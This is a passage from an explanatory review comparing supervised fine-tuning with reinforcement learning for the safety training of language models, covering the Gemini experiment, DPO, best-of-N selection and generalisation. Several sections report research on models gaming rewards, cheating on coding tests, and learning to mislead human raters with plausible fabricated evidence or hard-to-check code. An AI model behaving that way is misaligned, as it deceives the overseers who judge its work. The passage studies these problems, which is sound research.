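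To see how training changed the reasoning, the researchers also measured the models' uncertainty (entropy) about the next token around words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On unsafe prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 with SFT and to 0.09 with reinforcement learning, so both made the models more decisive. On AIME 2024, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 with SFT but only to 3.00 with reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues take the larger fall as a sign that SFT discourages the model from exploring alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the SFT model in this analysis scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, slightly above the original model's 46.3%, so the lower entropy did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

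The comparison isn't entirely even. SFT copied DeepSeek-R1's replies, while reinforcement learning used a reward model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of preferences. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from that additional information. AttaQ scores also come from a reward model, though a different one, and AIR-Bench counts how often a model refuses risky requests. Refusing harmless requests wouldn't lower a model's score on either test. Jia and colleagues also note that they didn't test deliberate attacks. Their results favour reinforcement learning over SFT on good data, but by a smaller margin than their conclusion suggests.

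### Gemini with SFT alone

The strongest evidence for SFT comes from much larger models. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* described an experiment by the company's language model interpretability team. The team fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using the company's SFT mixture. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

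They used five groups of tests:

- ODCV, a published benchmark of constraint violations by AI agents.
- Single prompts that present an alignment dilemma, adapted from the auditing tool Petri. A judge model decided whether Gemini made the wrong choice, and whether it realised that it was being tested.
- Harmful prompts, to measure unsafe replies, and harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure unnecessary refusals.
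- A programming task in which Gemini had to make an algorithm faster. A script that it could not edit timed the result, and a judge model checked whether Gemini had cheated.
- 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Judge models looked for several kinds of bad behaviour in Gemini's reasoning and replies.

Google DeepMind found that the two versions of each model scored very similarly across the tests. The researchers had expected a different result, and they now plan to try changing Gemini's behaviour during supervised fine-tuning. They limit the claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions.

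The result is more convincing because the tests covered a range of behaviours. The researchers measured unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe replies, so excessive refusal can't explain the match. They also tested for cheating, which reinforcement learning might make more common because it rewards high scores however the model gets them. The similar results suggest that the later stages did little to improve or harm Gemini's safety behaviour.

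Readers of the post raised several objections. One commenter suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. In that case, removing that stage would change little, and the experiment would reveal a weakness in Google's training rather than a strength of SFT. The commenter compared Gemini's manner to that of Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot of 2023, which the commenter believed had received reinforcement learning for instructions and refusals but not much else. Another reader pointed out that the writer Gwern had speculated that Sydney received SFT and no reinforcement learning at all. Sydney is therefore poor evidence for either side. The main objection doesn't depend on Sydney, because the experiment measures what Google's reinforcement learning added, not what a stronger safety stage could add.

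A commenter also asked how the pretrained models had scored before SFT. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate what SFT contributed from what pretraining did, which is why Google DeepMind credits the combination. Pretraining data now contains a lot of text about AI assistants, which could account for some of the behaviour.

Readers also asked about the SFT data. One wanted to know whether the team had used exactly the same data and settings as the first stage of production training. Another asked whether "SFT" meant conventional instruction datasets or also included training on the output of a specially prompted model. The post doesn't describe the data mixture. If some of the replies came from earlier Gemini models trained with reinforcement learning, the SFT data could have passed on the effects of that training. The finding would still matter to Google, which already has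 such data, but it would matter less to a small developer who hopes to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

The tests may also have missed real differences, as one commenter suggested about the Petri prompts. Those were single prompts, while some failures appear only after a user has pushed for several turns. Google DeepMind says that many of the problems its judge models found in the user prompts are probably false alarms, which make real differences harder to see. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of replies, and reinforcement learning halves the true rate of some bad behaviour from 0.2% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from about 0.7% to 0.6%.

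None of this makes the main finding unlikely. For two of the leading models of early 2026, a large company's SFT data was enough to reproduce nearly all the safety behaviour that the company's own tests could detect. It is unknown whether any of that data was selected using people's ratings.

### What each method damages

Training a model on a new task can weaken abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that SFT caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction-following. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. They gave a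 reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and used no KL penalty.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher model for the mathematics SFT examples. They sampled up to 16 solutions per problem and kept one whose final answer matched the answer key. For chemistry, they did the same with GPT-4o.

They trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs, so that the choice of settings wouldn't skew the results. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task considerably lowered scores elsewhere. In chemistry, larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off. The researchers also found that a robot learning to pick up a can forgot less with reinforcement learning.

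Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any digit of the right parity, so that a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. One SFT version learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which was always correct but far from the network's original outputs. Reinforcement learning let the network keep the correct answers it was already most likely to give. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

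The researchers then found the correct labels closest to the original network's own answers and used them for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore comes from examples that take the model further from its starting point than the task requires, not from the SFT loss itself.

In dialogue, too, most questions have many good answers, so the same reasoning should apply to rated replies. Let p be the model's current distribution over replies, and let R be 1 for accepted replies and 0 for the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from p and keeping only accepted replies gives the solution of

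$$\min_q D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] = 1.$$

Of all the ways to produce only acceptable replies, filtering the model's own output changes it least. The minimum distance is −log p(accepted). In the earlier example about savings, the filter accepts 70% of replies, so the distance is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. A teacher that always wrote the good reply A would also break no rules, but copying it would move the model by −log 0.2, or about 1.61. (The proof uses KL in the opposite direction from the measure that best predicted forgetting. In the digit experiment, both predicted it well.)

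The same calculation shows why reinforcement learning doesn't always stay close to the original model. With the graded rewards of the savings example and β = 0.2, the ideal RLHF policy is about 0.95 from the source, more than twice as far as the filtered one. It moves further because it weights A much more heavily than the dull but acceptable B. Shenfeld and colleagues gave all correct answers the same reward, so their rewards didn't push the models to favor one correct answer over another.

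RLHF can cause forgetting. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models lost some of GPT-3's ability on public language tests during reinforcement learning. They recovered much of it by mixing the pretraining objective into the updates, which worked better than a larger KL penalty and didn't reduce raters' preference for the model. The resulting models still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

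There is a dispute about why reinforcement learning forgets less. Lai and colleagues, working at the same time as the *RL's Razor* team, also found the advantage but attributed it to learning from wrong answers, which SFT ignores. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Trains on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the model itself | yes |
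| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no |
| SimPO | other models | yes |
| SFT | another model | no |

1–0 Reinforce forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO resembled SFT. On this evidence, forgetting depends on the source of the answers and not on the use of wrong answers. But the comparison covers only one task and one small model, and SimPO differs from GRPO in more than the source of its answers, so Lai and colleagues could still be right about other settings. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of frontier models is unknown and that nobody has yet explained why a shift on one task disrupts another.

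The result is encouraging for rated dialogue because 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the current model's own correct answers. A developer who trains a model on its own highly rated replies may therefore avoid most of the forgetting that teacher-written data causes.

Reinforcement learning has its own side effect of exaggerating whatever the reward favours. InstructGPT sometimes gave several possible answers to a question that had one clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded modesty and the reward model learned to do the same. When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional model for too long, it began telling people who asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". An ideal SFT model would use such a phrase only as often as it appears in its training examples.

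### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues asked people which reply they preferred, and raters can still prefer one reply when both are good. Google DeepMind counted failures. Once SFT has made failures rare, reinforcement learning can lower the count only slightly, even if it still makes replies clearer or more useful. Reinforcement learning may well add a lot to helpfulness and little to safety in the same model. The Gemini post doesn't test this, since its only measure related to helpfulness is unnecessary refusal.

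The method of searching for failures also matters. In the Sparrow and Constitutional AI tests, people wrote their messages as the conversation went along and could try a new approach when one failed. *Beyond SFT* and most of the Gemini tests used fixed prompts and automatic judges. A model that has learned good replies to familiar attacks could do well on fixed prompts and still fail against a persistent person. Training a model on its own conversations ought to help most against that kind of persistence.

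The reinforcement learning stages also had different aims. Bai and colleagues followed several models through training and had another model score their replies to 64 harmful prompts, 256 per prompt. The models rewarded for harmlessness became steadily less harmful, and the one rewarded only for helpfulness became more harmful. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety therefore depends on its reward and prompts. If most of Gemini's reinforcement learning rewarded success in mathematics and programming, *RL's Razor* suggests that other behaviour would change little and the safety behaviour from SFT would survive. That would reconcile the two findings, but Google DeepMind doesn't report what the stage rewarded.

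The largest differences probably come from the SFT data. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had to collect demonstrations from contractors. A company in 2026 can use years of user requests, along with replies from strong models already trained with reinforcement learning. As SFT data improves, it can contain more of what earlier models had to learn through reinforcement learning, so the measured contribution of a new reinforcement learning stage shrinks. In the *Beyond SFT* results, reinforcement learning appears indispensable when the SFT data is poor or badly matched.

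None of these experiments gave both methods the same human ratings of the same dialogues. The closest is the chemistry test in *RL's Razor*, which used an answer key instead of a human rater. It compared 1–0 Reinforce, which is SFT on the model's own accepted answers, with GRPO, a full reinforcement learning method that also learns from the model's own answers. 1–0 Reinforce did about as well as GRPO, but only because the model kept writing new answers as it improved.

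## Between one filtered pass and full reinforcement learning

A developer with a set of rated replies has options between fine-tuning on them once and running full RLHF. These methods differ in how strongly they push the model towards highly rated replies, who or what rates the replies, and whether the model keeps writing new replies as it improves.

| Method | Judge | Trains the policy against poor replies | Source of the replies |
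|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT | people | no | a stored set |
| SFT on best-of-N winners | reward model | no | one new batch |
| Repeated rejection sampling | reward model | no | a new batch each round |
| Direct preference optimization | people | yes | a stored set |
| Full RLHF | reward model | yes | new replies at every step |

### Picking the best of N

In a single pass of SFT on rated replies, the raters' time limits how selective the developer can be. A person can compare four replies, as most Sparrow raters did, but can hardly compare thirty.

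*Rejection sampling* leaves the choice to a reward model. Lambert describes four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a reward model.
2. Sample N replies to each prompt from the current model, typically 10 to 30 or more.
3. Score every reply.
4. Fine-tune on the best ones with the ordinary SFT loss.

The developer can keep the best reply to each prompt or the best replies overall. Suppose the two best answers to a cooking question score 0.9 and 0.7, and the best answer to a legal question scores 0.6. Selecting the best replies overall may keep both cooking answers and drop the legal one, so it favours easy prompts.

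A short calculation shows how far this selection can move a model. Give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the source's replies that score no higher. A random reply is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of N has density Nu^(N−1). If ties are negligible, the KL divergence from the source is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

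For N = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper bound on the distance, though researchers often used it as the exact value. If a model has two possible replies, each with probability 0.5, the distance cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, for any N. The paper also proved that the best of N beats a single reply from the source at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 89% for N = 8.

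In the earlier savings example, picking the best of eight gives almost the same policy as ideal RLHF with β = 0.2, and their distances from the source are similar (about 1.00 for best of eight and 0.95 for RLHF). In practice, SFT on the winners has to teach the model to write responses like them on its first attempt, without choosing among eight.

### Repeating the selection

Selection becomes much stronger when the improved model generates the next batch. If training reproduces the distribution of winners exactly and the judge's ranking stays the same, k rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round with N^k candidates. Three rounds of best-of-16 would then match best-of-4,096, with a KL bound of about 7.3, but need only 48 samples per prompt.

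Several methods from 2023 select replies this way. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on best-of-N replies. RAFT fine-tunes on a stream of replies ranked by a reward model. ReST samples a large batch of replies and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time, before sampling again.

SuperHF makes the rounds very short. Mukobi and colleagues sample a batch of replies, for example 16, keep the one with the highest reward, take one training step, and sample again. Their loss is

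$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

where p̃ is the distribution of the selected replies and π₀ is the starting model. Minimising the first term is SFT on the winners. The second term raises the loss when the policy stops giving probability to things that the starting model would write.

Without the second term, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar replies to different prompts. With β = 0.35, rewards levelled off slightly lower and the replies stayed almost as varied as the starting model's. Some of the collapsed models in the project added irrelevant platitudes to every reply or claimed to work in a large company's technical support team.

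Mukobi and colleagues found SuperHF much easier to run than PPO. In their search for good settings, 85.4% of SuperHF runs increased the reward, compared with 15.0% of PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. SuperHF took about six times as long per run, although they had spent months tuning PPO.

Full RLHF works in similarly short rounds. The main difference is that RLHF also lowers the probability of replies that score below expectation, whereas SuperHF discards them.

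### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses losing replies without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. They solve that equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

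The last term is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

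Here y_w is the winning reply and y_l the losing one. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered a reply's probability relative to the reference model, and β converts that change into reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's reduces the loss to about 0.626.

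The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model with SFT and save a copy as the reference.
2. Sample pairs of replies from it and have people choose the better one in each pair.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on those pairs.

Developers often reuse comparisons of replies from a model they can't access. For such data, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training DPO's reference model by SFT on the preferred replies. Training on preferred dialogue is then the first stage of DPO as well as an alternative to it.

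Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's current ranking is. The weight is 0.12 if the policy's implied reward is two points higher for the winner, and 0.88 if it is two points higher for the loser. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

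The savings example shows how much training can gain from the losing replies. Suppose raters choose between pairs of replies according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards of 1 for the good reply, 0.5 for the dull one and 0 for the rule-breaking one. They would prefer the rule-breaking reply to the good one 27% of the time. SFT on their winners would ideally give the three replies probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24, barely better than the source. DPO with β = 0.2 and unlimited data would infer the rewards from the same choices and give probabilities of 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01.

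Real datasets are much smaller, and most pairs have a single label. Training can then keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between two replies, even if a second rater would have chosen the other one. Because the loss depends only on the gap, halving the winner's probability and dividing the loser's by eight gives the same loss, 0.626, as the earlier change. The lost probability can go to replies that nobody has rated.

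### What losing replies and fresh samples add

A developer might get some of the benefits of repeated training from stored data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted pairs of safe and unsafe replies by difficulty. They counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's own reply resembled the safe reply more than the unsafe one. They then ran DPO in three stages, from easy to hard, and made the current model the new reference after each stage.

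The tests used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the safety training. Compared with standard DPO on the same pairs, the staged method reduced harmful replies on unfamiliar tests by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and successful jailbreaks by 16.5 points. The model wrote no new training replies, so the gain must come from the order of the examples and the moving reference.

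Training on fresh samples worked better than training on stored replies in the 2025 experiments by Swamy and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, described earlier, even when both kinds of training included poor replies. Together these results suggest adding fresh samples to SFT before losing replies, at least for improving summaries and reducing forgetting. Neither experiment measured how often a dialogue agent breaks a rule, and for that problem a losing reply may be the only example of what to avoid.

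### Why more optimisation can make replies worse

All these methods raise the score the judge gives, which is useful only as long as the judge is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, gives an obviously wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives a wrong but convincing answer 10% of the time. A reward model scores the convincing errors slightly above the correct answers and the obvious errors lowest. The table shows what happens as the reward model chooses from more candidates.

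| Candidates (N) | KL bound | Correct | Convincing error | Obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 43% | 57% | less than 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 19% | 81% | less than 0.1% |

At first, selection mostly removes obvious errors, so accuracy rises. Once few obvious errors remain, selection mostly replaces correct answers with convincing errors, which lowers accuracy even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

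Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

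The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues had fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

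Selecting replies by a reward model's score can overstate the true gain in quality for two reasons. If the model's errors are random noise, selection favours replies whose scores are too high by chance. When the noise varies as much as the true quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it. When quality falls as scores rise, the cause is probably replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of most answers it has seen, and then reward a policy for absurdly long ones.

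Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the settings used. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

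A follow-up from September 2026 examines how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model replies as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

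where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps very slowly. If log M has to quadruple to double the gain, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 replies per test prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. This test therefore barely distinguishes the first two. The researchers reweighted sampled replies instead of training a policy, and the gold judge was again a model.

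By this formula, Sparrow's reranking over eight replies was cautious. Its K was at most 1.2, whereas the logarithm would be about 4.6 with about 50,000 comparisons, even if only one reply in a thousand were relevant to a given prompt.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences for their output followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Kumar and colleagues saw a mild case in 2026. One of their models wrote slightly worse replies after five passes over the data in each stage, so they used four.

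### When the raters are fooled

Gao and colleagues treated the gold labels as correct, so their experiment could not show what happens when people misjudge replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that case with two tasks. In QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

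Wen and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter models trained by SFT on human-written answers and programs, then trained them further with PPO. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

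Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table's last column covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
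| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed after PPO, but they gave more plausible made-up evidence for wrong answers and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less.

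A later check of the code greatly weakened the QuALITY result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models' input did not include the passage. PPO therefore had almost no way to make the model's answers more accurate, though it could make them sound right.

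Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer model that could read them, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they did not rerun the training.

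Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction and presents its setup as standard practice. The experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward can't distinguish true answers from false ones. It provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward is usually based on more information.

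*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence for a milder effect. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose markedly, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Whether imitation avoids the problem

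SFT on one batch of rated replies limits how much the model can exploit the judge, because the model can't search for new ways to please it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, people accept every correct answer and convincing error but reject the obvious errors. The ideal SFT model then answers correctly 83% of the time and gives a convincing error 17% of the time. Repeating the filter leaves these proportions unchanged, but repeated best-of-N selection by the flawed reward model would make nearly every answer a convincing error.

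But the filter also makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Before training, one wrong answer in five was convincing, and afterwards all of them are. A test like the one Wen and colleagues ran could therefore show that people accept more wrong answers after SFT too, even as accuracy improves.

Many errors can pass the filter. Before PPO, the evaluators in the first QuALITY setting accepted 41% of wrong answers and misjudged 43% of answers overall. If about half the answers were correct, roughly 40% of those they accepted were wrong. SFT on the accepted answers would train the model on all these errors. That task was unusually hard to judge in three minutes, and raters would do much better on a question such as whether an agent claimed to have eaten lunch.

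Once a reward model selects the replies, the SFT loss offers little protection against the policy exploiting that model. SuperHF trains only on winning replies, but without a KL penalty its policy still collapsed onto a few high-scoring phrases. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-N sampling over-optimised the reward model without training the policy. Exploitation depends on how strongly the developer selects and on the reward model's errors, so a developer who replaces PPO with many rounds of rejection sampling should still expect it.

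Mukobi and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on the winning replies from 49,516 human comparisons, which is close to Sparrow's preference rule. GPT-4 rated it competitive with the other models, while both of their PPO models did worse despite training on a reward. One SuperHF model had the best overall rating but lost to the SFT model when GPT-4 compared the two directly. GPT-4's preferences were circular, so they don't establish a winner, but they suggest that for a small team, a single pass on human-rated replies can be hard to beat.

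Its weakness is that the preferred reply may only be the less bad of the two. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety comparisons, and it classed 82.2% of the preferred replies as unsafe. A reward model or DPO can still learn from such a pair which reply is less harmful, but SFT would teach the model to write the unsafe reply that was preferred. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, the main fault was that 87.2% of the rejected replies were classed as safe. SFT ignores those replies, while DPO would train the model against them.

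## Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Users will ask an assistant things that none of its training dialogues cover, so a developer who fine-tunes on rated dialogue relies on the model to apply what it has learned to new situations. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models do this badly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and well after reinforcement learning. Later work traced much of the difference to the SFT data.

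### The memorisation claim

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images.

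Both methods started from the same copy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already gone through some SFT, and both used the same amount of compute. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules, measured as the percentage of games solved in the card game and the percentage of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
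| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped only a little with the cards. After SFT, a model that had chosen four in five navigation steps correctly got almost every step wrong.

The reinforcement learning runs had extra help from a program that checked each answer and reported the result, after which the model could try again. With up to ten rounds of checking, accuracy on the new card values rose by 6.0 points, but with one round it rose by 0.5. Some of the advantage may therefore come from practice in using feedback.

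### Narrow prompts, missing reasoning and too few examples

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied how the SFT models fail on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt said to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, the success rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 98% to zero.

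When the researchers then kept the new prompt but scored the old words as correct, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

Lin and colleagues remedied this by giving the four moves random names in every training example and stating the names in the prompt. Success with three unfamiliar naming schemes rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. The change did not help with harder puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes. The model solved 9% of these, compared with 19% after ordinary SFT. When the examples had both varied prompts and written reasoning, success rose to 40% on the hard puzzles and to at least 97% with the unfamiliar names. A model trained with reinforcement learning reached 10% on the hard puzzles and between 55% and 76% with the unfamiliar names.

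This comparison favours SFT in two ways. The written reasoning came from another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes weak, since the Llama version solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Reinforcement learning still beat the best SFT model by 37% to 23% on one of the hardest card tests, which used five cards.

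The amount of training data also affects how well SFT carries over. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that SFT experiments often use one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses several attempts (eight in their experiments). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one solution per problem did less well. SFT on about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used, did about as well, even though some 98,000 had wrong final answers. SFT on the best mixture of sources did better than reinforcement learning.

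Hou and colleagues think the larger sets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. If so, keeping only the best reply to each prompt could discard variety that would help the model later. This doesn't imply that developers should train on bad dialogue, because a wrong solution often contains many correct steps, while a reply that invents a medical fact may have little worth copying.

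The best mixture took 90% of its data from the model trained with reinforcement learning. It shows how much a model can learn through SFT, but a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to reproduce it. Part of the original gap may also be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, a model trained with SFT on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below guessing, probably because it failed to present its answers in the expected form.

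Some SFT experiments may have stopped training too soon. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere, and it followed instructions less well than before. After eight passes, its score on hard science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 68.9%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same training. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered the larger model's science score to 38.4%, so longer training does not make up for poor examples.

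### From puzzles to safe dialogue

A failure like the one in Sokoban could plausibly occur in dialogue. Glaese and colleagues normally gave Sparrow's trained models the same kind of handwritten prompt throughout. If a company later added an instruction to such a prompt, for example not to discuss a pending lawsuit, a model that had never seen its prompt change during training might ignore the instruction. Varying the instructions in the training dialogues should help.

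Carrying good behaviour over to new situations is harder in dialogue than in the puzzles, where the prompt states the new rule and a program can check the answer. A dialogue agent often has to recognise, without a reminder in the prompt, that an old principle applies to a new situation. Better reasoning does not guarantee that it will. When Ren and colleagues tested their three models on harmful requests, they found that the training that had improved reasoning had also made all of them less safe.

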